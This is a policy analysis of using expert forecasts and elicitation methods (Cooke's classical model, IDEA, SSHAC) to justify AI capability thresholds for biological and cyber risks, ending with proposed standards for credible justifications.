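A ban such as "no model may help anyone make a biological weapon" also needs a threshold. Any good general-purpose model would help a little, so a regulator would have to say how much help is too much. A forbidden act, such as knowingly giving a weapons programme access to a model, is easier to define than a forbidden ability. The main advantage of a legal ban is that a company can't loosen it when one of its own models comes close to the limit.

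### Does every threshold imply a probability?

Supporters of forecasts can argue that all these approaches rely on unstated estimates. Righetti writes that decision-makers need assumptions beyond capability test results to decide whether to act, or how seriously. Raman and colleagues note that capability thresholds can implicitly encode a risk tolerance. If so, stating the probability makes an existing assumption easier to criticise without adding a new one.

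A calculation shows how far this is true. Suppose safeguards would cost $50 million a year and would remove all the risk that a model adds of an epidemic killing 100,000 people. At $8.75 million per life, the figure that American emergency planners use, such an epidemic would cost $875 billion in lives alone. The safeguards are worth their price if the model adds a yearly risk of more than

$50 million / $875 billion ≈ 0.006%

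or about 1 in 17,500. A company that accepts these figures and still refuses the safeguards is acting as if the added risk were smaller than that. The calculation also explains why failing to rule out a capability can be reason enough to act, since no current test could exclude a risk so small.

However, the company's decision shows only which side of 1 in 17,500 it thinks the risk is on. If it buys the safeguards, it might believe that the added risk is 0.01% or 10%. The company might also buy them to satisfy a customer or a court, or refuse them because other people would bear most of the $875 billion. So a threshold commits whoever sets it to a rough limit on the probability of harm, if they care about the harm. That doesn't mean a panel of forecasters can supply a more precise figure that deserves to replace the limit.

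The usual reply is that people trust a number more than the evidence behind it warrants. Righetti's own report illustrates the danger, although it is unusually open about uncertainty. Its abstract gives the central estimate of 1.0% and describes all the forecasts as highly uncertain, but leaves out that the range went up to 13%. Jackson and colleagues warn that adding detail to a risk model can worsen this problem when data are sparse, because the results look more accurate but depend on more guesses.

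This is a good argument for publishing ranges and keeping models simple, but a weaker one for replacing numbers with words, because "significant" help can also sound as though someone has measured it. The argument is strongest when a number automatically triggers a decision, because then nobody has to look at the range.

### The 2008 review of American bioterrorism estimates

The United States government has tried to guide policy with experts' estimates of the probability of biological attack. In 2006, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed an assessment of 28 biological agents to help the government prioritise biodefence spending. Dozens of experts estimated the probability of each step in an attack, including the terrorists' choices of pathogen and target. The National Research Council, then the research arm of the US National Academies, reviewed the assessment in 2008 and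 advised against basing decisions on it until DHS had corrected its faults.

The reviewers objected to treating an attacker's choices like earthquakes or equipment failures, not to expert forecasts in general. Terrorists can see which targets the government has protected and attack something else, so the probability that they choose a particular attack should be "an output of analysis, not an input". The review's summary said that "the exclusive use of subjectively assessed probabilities for terrorist decisions is inappropriate", but also that probability theory suited the task and that DHS needed no alternative to it.

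In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), five of the reviewers illustrated the problem with the attacks of 11 September 2001. They argue that experts would beforehand have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as a target and to aeroplanes as the weapon, and that multiplying these together would have made the risk look insignificant.

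The example proves less than it seems to, because small probabilities for individual attacks can add up to a large total. If terrorists were certain to attack and had 100 equally likely combinations of target and weapon, each would have a probability of 1%, but a forecaster who added them up would get the correct total of 100%. The method fails when a government uses the separate probabilities to decide what to protect, because attackers don't choose among the combinations at random.

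Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show that even well-calibrated forecasts can mislead a defender. In their example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one of the attacks to 100,000, or from both to 200,000. Attack B looks like the attacker's obvious choice, so a defender following a conventional analysis would spend the whole budget on defending against it.

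But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 40% chance that it won't, in which case the attacker switches to A. Defending only against B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Splitting the budget saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. The original probabilities were correct, but the attacker acted on information that the defender didn't have. A capable AI model could help an attacker find out which plans would fail.

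### What the reviewers proposed instead

The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the review, suggests three kinds of model to use alongside the existing one. In a decision tree, the terrorist picks whichever option does the most expected damage, while chance still governs events such as whether a step succeeds. A game-theoretic model also has each side respond to the other, but it varies the consequences at random. The remaining proposal is an optimisation in three stages. The government chooses its defences *d*, the attacker sees them and chooses an attack *a*, and the government then responds with measures *m*:

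min<sub>d</sub> max<sub>a</sub> min<sub>m</sub> [D(d, a) − M(d, a, m)]

Here D is the expected damage before the response and M is the damage the response prevents. The best defence leaves the least damage after the worst attack. The chapter also recommends exercises in which people play the terrorists, though it notes that these reveal weaknesses without showing how to divide a budget.

DHS (2008) disputed much of this in a reply to a draft of the review. It said the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had already considered terrorists' aims and decision-making. It also objected that the proposed models amounted to planning for the worst case, because they assumed terrorists knew which choices would do the most damage, which even the government's own models could not always predict. A realistic version would need data on what terrorists *believe* an attack would do, and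 DHS said no such data existed.

The proposed models help a government divide its defences on the assumption that someone will attack, but they would not settle where a company should place a capability threshold. The company also needs to know how likely an attack is, and the review advised DHS to remove the stage that estimated how often terrorists would start one. If a company assumed that an attack was certain and that the attacker would choose the most damaging option, almost any capability with a plausible route to harm would be over the threshold.

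The review's criticism applies to Righetti's model, which uses expert judgement to estimate the share of people who attempt an attack each year. It applies less strongly than it would to a forecast about one organised group, because the model covers many unconnected individuals, most of whom would not study the government's defences. The criticism is more serious for forecasts about safeguards, because attackers can see which developers have strong filters and use another developer's AI model. A forecast that assumes they will keep trying the protected AI model will exaggerate how much the filters reduce the total risk.

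Brown and Cox offer a compromise that is easier to apply to thresholds. The defender would set out a range of probabilities consistent with the evidence, then choose the action whose worst-case expected loss within that range is smallest. Applied to the risk curve, with a range from half to twice the forecast, this rule gives the 18% threshold rather than the 29% one. The result depends on what the company includes in the range. If it includes every probability that nobody can disprove, the threshold falls to the bottom of the scale.

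### Ranking thresholds by relative risk

Forecasts could still help with smaller tasks, such as checking whether a company's biological threshold allows more risk than its cyber threshold. If forecasters overestimate both risks fivefold, the comparison stays the same. Jackson and colleagues similarly note that two risk models can give very different estimates of yearly damage but identify the same safeguards as most helpful. DHS reported that a second, simpler analysis had reproduced 75% to 80% of its priorities.

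The errors may not be the same in both fields, though. The worm survey's forecasts of damage were at least ten times the historical average, and nobody knows whether forecasts of epidemics are inflated by as much. Treating attackers' choices as chance events can also change the ranking and may underestimate the risk, according to Parnell's findings reported in Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk*.

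A ranking also doesn't show how large the risks are. DHS had published only relative scores, and the National Research Council objected that decision-makers need some sense of how large the probabilities and consequences are. A company could use a ranking to make its thresholds consistent with one another, but all of them might still be too high.

### Acting on an upper percentile

A cautious company could compare its risk tolerance with the top of a forecaster's range instead of the middle. With Righetti's figures, that means using a yearly risk of 13% instead of 1.0%. A 13% risk would exceed any tolerance a company is likely to propose.

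A less extreme reason to go above the median is that the average is the right figure to compare with a tolerance for probability. The average is higher than the median when a range stretches much further up than down. For example, a lognormal distribution, a common choice for such quantities, has an average of about 3.4% if its median is 1.0% and its 95th percentile is 13%. Using the median is therefore too lax, even for a company that isn't trying to be especially cautious.

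Using an upper percentile also gives companies a reason to pay for research, since better evidence could narrow the range and raise the threshold. But the decision then depends on the forecaster's most extreme figure, which has the least evidence behind it. A forecaster who admits to knowing little will also produce a stricter threshold than an overconfident one.

### Rejecting a threshold that is too high

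The most defensible of these limited uses is to use forecasts to reject thresholds but never to approve them. This fits the workshop paper's finding that current risk models may give only lower bounds, while setting thresholds requires upper bounds. Even in cybersecurity, where researchers have detailed catalogues of attack methods, the models cover only some of what could go wrong. There are no past cases of AI systems escaping human control to guide the choice of scenarios, and no field has an objective test for whether a set of scenarios is complete. Jackson and colleagues still consider such estimates useful for comparing safeguards or finding the main routes to harm.

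A lower bound on added risk is enough to reject a threshold. Suppose a company will tolerate 0.5 points of added risk and proposes a threshold at the capability Righetti studied. Righetti's central estimate is that lone attackers would add about 0.9 points. If that is right, the threshold is too high, whatever organised groups or other weapons would add. If the estimate had been 0.2 points, the company still could not have concluded that its threshold was low enough, because the omitted routes might add another 0.5 points.

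Combining several models doesn't remove this asymmetry. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing models built on different assumptions, as climate scientists do, and agreement between those models would be somewhat reassuring. But averaging them doesn't account for routes to harm that they all omit.

An incomplete model gives a lower bound only if it doesn't overstate the risk from the routes it includes. The low end of Righetti's range is 0.1 points of added risk, which is below the company's tolerance, so even this rejection depends on trusting the central estimate. The worm survey gives firmer grounds for rejecting a threshold, because even its lower estimate of the added risk was five times a tolerance of two points.

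## Minimum standards for a credible justification

Even a developer that uses forecasts only to reject thresholds has to trust somebody's central estimate. Nuclear regulators have relied on expert probabilities since the 1970s, and volcanologists, seismologists and public health agencies now do so too. These fields have developed ways to test experts, structure their discussions and record how the experts reached their answers. AI researchers have adopted only some of these methods.

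### Testing the experts

The best-known method is the *classical model*, which Roger Cooke and colleagues first proposed in 1988. Experts answer the questions that matter alongside *seed questions*, whose answers the organisers know or soon will. For each question, an expert gives a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If the expert is well calibrated, over many questions about 5% of the true values will fall below the low value, 45% between the low value and the median, 45% between the median and the high value, and 5% above the high value.

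The calibration score measures how well an expert's results fit that pattern. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula:

C = P(χ²<sub>3</sub> ≥ 2N Σ s<sub>k</sub> ln(s<sub>k</sub> / p<sub>k</sub>))

Here N is the number of seed questions, p<sub>k</sub> is the expected share of true values in interval k, out of four, and s<sub>k</sub> is the actual share. The sum is zero for a perfect fit and grows as the fit gets worse. C is roughly the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck, so scores range from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

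An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst picks the cut-off that gives the weighted combination the best score on the seed questions.

Suppose three panellists answer ten seed questions, such as how models will score on new virology tests, and also forecast how much risk a certain model would add.

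| | Panellist A | Panellist B | Panellist C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Product | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.005 |
| Weight, with a cut-off of 0.05 | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| Forecast of added risk (points) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

Panellist C gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true values fell outside them. With equal weights, the panel's forecast is 0.83 points of added risk. With performance weights, it is 0.85 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.29 points. If the tolerance is half a point, the model is past the threshold only under equal weights. The organisers therefore need to choose the weighting rule before they see the forecasts.

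*Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) describes a panel whose task was similar to comparing the world with and without an AI model. Nine specialists estimated what fishing and water use in the Great Lakes would be worth if ships had never brought in invasive species. The 13 seed questions covered fish catches, angling and water costs in 2006, and government agencies later published the answers. The experts' calibration scores ranged from roughly one in a billion to 0.45, and only two of the nine received any weight. The performance-weighted combination scored 0.93 for calibration, compared with 0.04 for the equally weighted one. The two combinations gave similar central estimates of the damage, but the equally weighted ranges were 34% wider on average.

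### Whether performance weights help

Most experts do badly on seed questions. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, only 87 of 320 experts had a calibration score above 0.05. Reputation is a poor substitute for this kind of testing. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' rankings of one another matched their experience and publication records but not their performance.

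The evidence that performance weights improve forecasts is fairly good, though much of it comes from the method's developers. In an early comparison, performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this comparison tested the weights on the same seed questions that had produced them, and used the score that the method is designed to maximise.

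Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, calculated performance weights from 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights in 42 of 49 studies, but the advantage came from narrower ranges. Their average calibration score on the held-back questions was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. This is a poor trade when placing a capability threshold, because a range that excludes the truth is more dangerous than one that is too wide.

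Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were due to chance. They shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times and scored the shuffled panels. If chance explained all the differences, the real panel's average calibration score should have exceeded 95% of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Some experts are therefore better calibrated than others, at least on questions of the same kind.

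The weights can be very unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, eight experts received weight in at least one of the tests that held back three questions. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0 to 100% depending on which three were held back. Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests validate the method in general rather than any particular set of weights. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites critics who think ten seed questions are too few to show whether an expert is calibrated. By their calculation, detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

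### When the seed questions differ from the real ones

Performance on seed questions is useful only if it predicts performance on the questions of interest. According to Colson and Cooke, general knowledge questions are unsuitable as seed questions because experts do no better on them than other people, and the results don't predict performance in the expert's own field. Even for good seed questions, researchers have rarely been able to check directly whether performance carries over. They later observed the quantities of interest in only two of the 45 early studies and none of the 33 later ones.

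For AI risk, the questions that organisers can use to test panellists are especially far from the ones they need answered. They can ask about test scores, the results of laboratory trials or the yearly cost of cyberattacks, but the answers don't show whether a panellist can judge how many people will try to start an epidemic. Predicting test scores, for example, requires no knowledge of terrorists. The classical model also scores the ranges that experts give for quantities, whereas a risk curve consists of single probabilities for events that may never happen.

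The answers to seed questions about AI also tend to share a cause. If progress is unexpectedly fast, a well-calibrated forecaster may be wrong about six test scores at once and look incompetent. Calleo shows that related questions carry less information than the same number of independent ones. In three studies, of political violence, terrorism and oil markets, 18 to 21 seed questions were equivalent to only about 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them can carry more information than about 15 independent ones.

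The political violence study is a reason for caution because forecasts of biological attacks depend on similar knowledge. All 15 experts had calibration scores below 0.001, and the classical model gave 98% of the weight to one of them. Correcting for related questions cut that share to 85%, but the panel still looked poorly calibrated.

The medical study *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients* reports that performance weighting gave two surgical residents 93% of the weight in a panel of nine. Across the cases, this lowered the estimated chance of death within 30 days from 21–63% with equal weights to 12–51%. An industry-wide threshold that depended this heavily on two people would be hard to defend. For AI risk, seed questions are better suited to identifying badly overconfident panellists than to setting weights, and the organisers should publish the threshold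 with and without performance weights.

### Structuring the discussion

In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts make private estimates, discuss them and revise them privately. The organisers then combine the results mathematically. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguities and share evidence, and experts don't have to agree. For each quantity, they give the lowest and highest plausible values, then a best guess, then their confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. This order is meant to reduce overconfidence.

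SaferAI has used the protocol for both its Cybench pilot and its larger cyber models. The pilot ran the whole protocol in two hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends spreading the rounds over a longer period, with calibration exercises beforehand and superforecasters to question the experts' reasoning. SaferAI also ran a simple check on one of its reviewers by secretly altering three of 12 probabilities and the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three.

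Earthquake specialists pay more attention to who plays which role. In the 1980s, two large studies of earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the eastern United States gave very different results. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) examined why, and concluded in 1997 that many of the pitfalls were procedural and not technical. Its guidance has four levels:

- At Level 1, a small team reviews the literature and judges what range of views it supports.
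- At Level 2, the team also consults the scientists who hold those views.
- At Level 3, scientists present and challenge competing models at workshops, and independent reviewers follow the study throughout.
- At Level 4, each member of a panel makes a separate assessment, and a facilitator combines them.

Higher levels suit decisions with more at stake. At every level, the people who weigh the evidence must represent the full range of technically defensible views, including those they disagree with. Scientists who argue for a particular model have a separate role. A frontier developer's employees could likewise explain to a panel what its AI model can do without helping to estimate the risk.

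In *Use (and Abuse) of Expert Elicitation in Support of Decision Making for Public Policy* (2014), the risk analyst Granger Morgan argues that elicitation should build on the best available research, and that decision-makers should use it only when that research will not give them enough knowledge in time to act. Elicitation therefore does not justify skipping a laboratory trial.

Colson and Cooke cite two other warnings from Morgan. The first is that there may be no experts who can predict an outcome that depends heavily on human behaviour, which could well include the number of people who will attempt a biological attack. In that case, the organisers could ask the panel only about the technical steps and calculate a threshold for each of several assumed numbers of attempts. The second is that combining experts' judgements into a single distribution is not always best. When a panel splits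 into camps, a regulator learns more from a separate threshold for each camp than from an average that nobody believes.

### Nine standards

These methods, together with the errors and temptations that AI forecasters face, suggest nine standards for a forecast that a developer or regulator cites to justify a threshold.

1. The decision-maker publishes the tolerance and the baseline before anyone collects forecasts. Otherwise, a company can pick a tolerance that fits the answer.
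2. Every question is specific enough for a stranger to say later whether the event happened. Otherwise, panellists may answer different questions.
3. A body that the developer does not control runs the elicitation and owns the results. Otherwise, the developer can choose a favourable wording or bury an unwelcome forecast.
4. That body chooses experts by a rule it has already published. Otherwise, it can stack the panel.
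5. Panellists also answer seed questions. Otherwise, nobody can tell confidence from skill.
6. The panel answers in several formats, such as percentages and frequencies. Otherwise, the threshold may be a product of the wording.
7. The body publishes every answer, without names, and the reasons for it. Otherwise, a single median can hide two camps.
8. The body also publishes how far the threshold moves under other defensible choices. Otherwise, a few convenient choices can add up unnoticed.
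9. The forecast has an expiry date, and certain events trigger a new one sooner. Otherwise, a threshold can outlive the facts behind it.

Abaluck's five components, which run from the condition to the model's causal role, are a good minimum for wording a forecast question. A question used to set thresholds also needs to specify the safeguards in place and the rival models on sale, and both forecasts being compared should assume the same speed of AI progress.

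Abaluck would write questions in the same form about more frequent events, including release dates, the test scores of unreleased models and security incidents short of disaster. Many of these would resolve within months, which would make them convenient seed questions. Organisers could mix them with questions about disease outbreaks, laboratory accidents and past attacks to reduce the problem of shared causes.

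Outside control requires more than hiring a consultant. Jackson and colleagues report a warning from their workshop that an organisation should not audit a developer to which it has previously provided services. They list random assignment of evaluators as one possible remedy. The outside body also depends on the developer for information about the model. Abaluck proposes regular audits to check whether this information is complete, with penalties for deliberate concealment rising from fines to criminal liability.

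Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop did not agree on how often to update risk models, but they generally thought that new evidence should prompt updates, not just a fixed schedule. Plausible triggers include a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, an important test result or the failure of a central assumption. The organisers would have to record each assumption and the evidence for it, so that someone can notice when one fails. Such a trigger would have prompted an update to the virology forecasts within months, when o3 matched the best expert team.

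Four of the nine standards are indispensable because nobody can fix their absence later. They are a tolerance set in advance, resolvable questions, outside control, and publication of answers and reasons. Once a company has seen the forecasts, it cannot prove that it would have chosen the same tolerance without them. Later analysis cannot show how panellists would have answered a clearer question, or recover a forecast that a developer never released.

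The other five improve a forecast, but critics who have all the experts' answers can partly compensate if one is missing. They can recalculate the threshold with a different average, exclude suspicious answers and notice when a forecast is out of date. The published selection rule is the closest to essential, because critics cannot add answers from people the organisers did not select. Seed questions and multiple formats are less essential, partly because small panels and scarce questions limit what they can show.

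### How the existing studies measure up

None of the six biological and cyber studies was designed to place a capability threshold. None starts from a tolerance, and the researchers had no threshold to test for sensitivity or give an expiry date. Research organisations, not developers, ran all six. The table compares the studies' questions and how far anyone could check the answers.

| Study | Could a stranger resolve the question? | Test of the forecasters | Second estimate |
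|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's biology survey | Mostly, but any human-caused epidemic counts, with or without AI | Superforecasters' past record; one forecast of AI progress soon resolved | Separate medians for experts and superforecasters |
| Righetti's six-quantity model | Partly; many failed plots may never become public | Superforecasters' past record | 11 reviewers, who had already seen the author's figures |
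| Parry and colleagues' survey on laboratory uplift | Mostly, with the same gap as the biology survey | The result of one trial | A second round after the trial |
| Cybench pilot | No; experts read it in different ways | None | Two discussion groups |
| SaferAI's nine cyber models | Partly; records of losses are incomplete | Practice exercises | Human and simulated experts, compared on one model |
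| Halstead and Righetti's worm study | Partly; nobody can count the hackers in the condition | Comparison with past damage | A separate risk model |

Parry and colleagues' survey comes closest to the standards, because it covers several levels of one capability and has a real result to check the panel against. The worm study has the most useful second estimate, because its risk model and its survey gave different estimates.

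The Cybench pilot is the weakest forecast but a good example of openness. Murray and colleagues published every anonymous estimate and reported how many invited experts dropped out at each stage. Reports that list only the people who took part don't show who declined or never received an invitation.

A company cannot now turn one of these studies into a credible justification by adding a tolerance, because it has already seen the results. It would need to elicit new forecasts. A regulator with no stake in the answer would face less suspicion if it used the existing ones.

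### What current rules require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a forecast. According to Jackson and colleagues, the code calls on signatories with the most advanced models both to model and to estimate systemic risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Signatories are supposed to use "state of the art" methods, but the code does not define them and researchers have not agreed on what they are, so a signatory could claim to meet the standard with either a two-hour workshop or a year-long study.

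California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish both the assessments and the protections tied to their thresholds. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to set up and disclose safety frameworks for severe harms, including AI-assisted biological weapons, and to report critical safety incidents. These duties help meet the publication standard, and incident reports could eventually supply seed questions. But as Jackson and colleagues summarise them, neither law specifies how to obtain a probability of harm or who should collect it, so a company could publish a threshold with only a verbal justification.

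Outside auditors may soon check some of this. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline implements the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

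An auditor could verify much of the list without knowing any virology, by checking when the tolerance was set, confirming who ran the elicitation and comparing the published answers with the originals. But an auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, and one that helped design the elicitation would be checking its own work. The new standards for internal controls would be a natural place to require a tolerance set in advance and a record of every forecast the company commissions, including those it does not use.

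### Cost, speed and secrecy

Elicitation takes a lot of expert time. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* estimates that one risk model can require up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the relevant kind of attack. The cost is manageable, since ten experts each working 80 hours at $250 an hour would cost $200,000, about a tenth of the price of the Active Site trial. But too few people have both kinds of knowledge to do this for every developer and every risk.

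Developers could share the work, since a forecast about a capability level applies to any company's model with the same safeguards and access. Organisers could also follow the SSHAC example and match the effort to the decision. A small team could make a rough estimate first and assemble a full panel only if the answer might change the threshold. In the worm study, for example, greater precision would have made little difference to someone with a tolerance of two points.

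AI systems that simulate experts would be much cheaper, but Jackson and colleagues point out that this could be circular, because the system making the estimate may have the same design as the one under assessment. In SaferAI's ransomware model, simulated experts also gave much lower estimates than human experts did. Simulated experts could help draft questions or find gaps in a risk model, but they cannot yet credibly replace the panel. Human panels may also perform worse when they meet online. Colson and Cooke note that experts in a set of remote studies for the World Health Organization performed worse than those in mostly face-to-face studies, but are unsure whether the format was the cause.

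Speed is a harder problem because several new models may come out while a panel is still at work. Because the panel assesses a level of capability rather than a particular product, its forecast can cover each new model until the forecast expires or an event triggers a new one. A standing panel could then revise its estimates without starting again. A sudden rise in automated forecasts of the kind Abaluck proposes could also prompt the panel to meet. Abaluck's analysis in June 2026 found that the best AI systems forecast about as well as the median member of the public but worse than superforecasters, which may be accurate enough for this purpose.

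The justification still needs a rule for the period between a trigger and the new forecast. If the old threshold stayed in force, a developer that benefited from it would have a reason to delay the new forecast. The developer could instead apply the strictest threshold in the range that the organisers published with the old forecast. If the range were 18% to 50% of novices, for example, it would use 18% until the panel finished. This would sometimes delay a harmless model but give the developer a reason to help the panel finish quickly.

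The case for secrecy is strongest for the reasons behind a forecast. A virologist who explains which step of an attack AI makes easier may help attackers. Developers also have trade secrets, and governments have intelligence that they cannot publish. The numbers are much less sensitive, because an attacker learns almost nothing from knowing that one panellist said 0.4% and another 3%.

Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, with general findings made public and detailed scenarios and parameters shared with trusted technical bodies. They also suggest legal protection for those who report a risk in good faith before anyone has a remedy, since companies may otherwise keep quiet. For a capability threshold, the public tier should contain the tolerance, the exact questions unless they are themselves dangerous, every numerical answer and a summary of the reasons. Reviewers with security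 clearance could read the rest and state publicly whether the summary is fair and whether anything withheld would move the threshold.

The public would still have to trust those reviewers, as outsiders had to trust METR's judgement of the evidence Anthropic redacted. But if the numbers were public, critics could recalculate the threshold themselves and would have to trust the reviewers only about the reasons.
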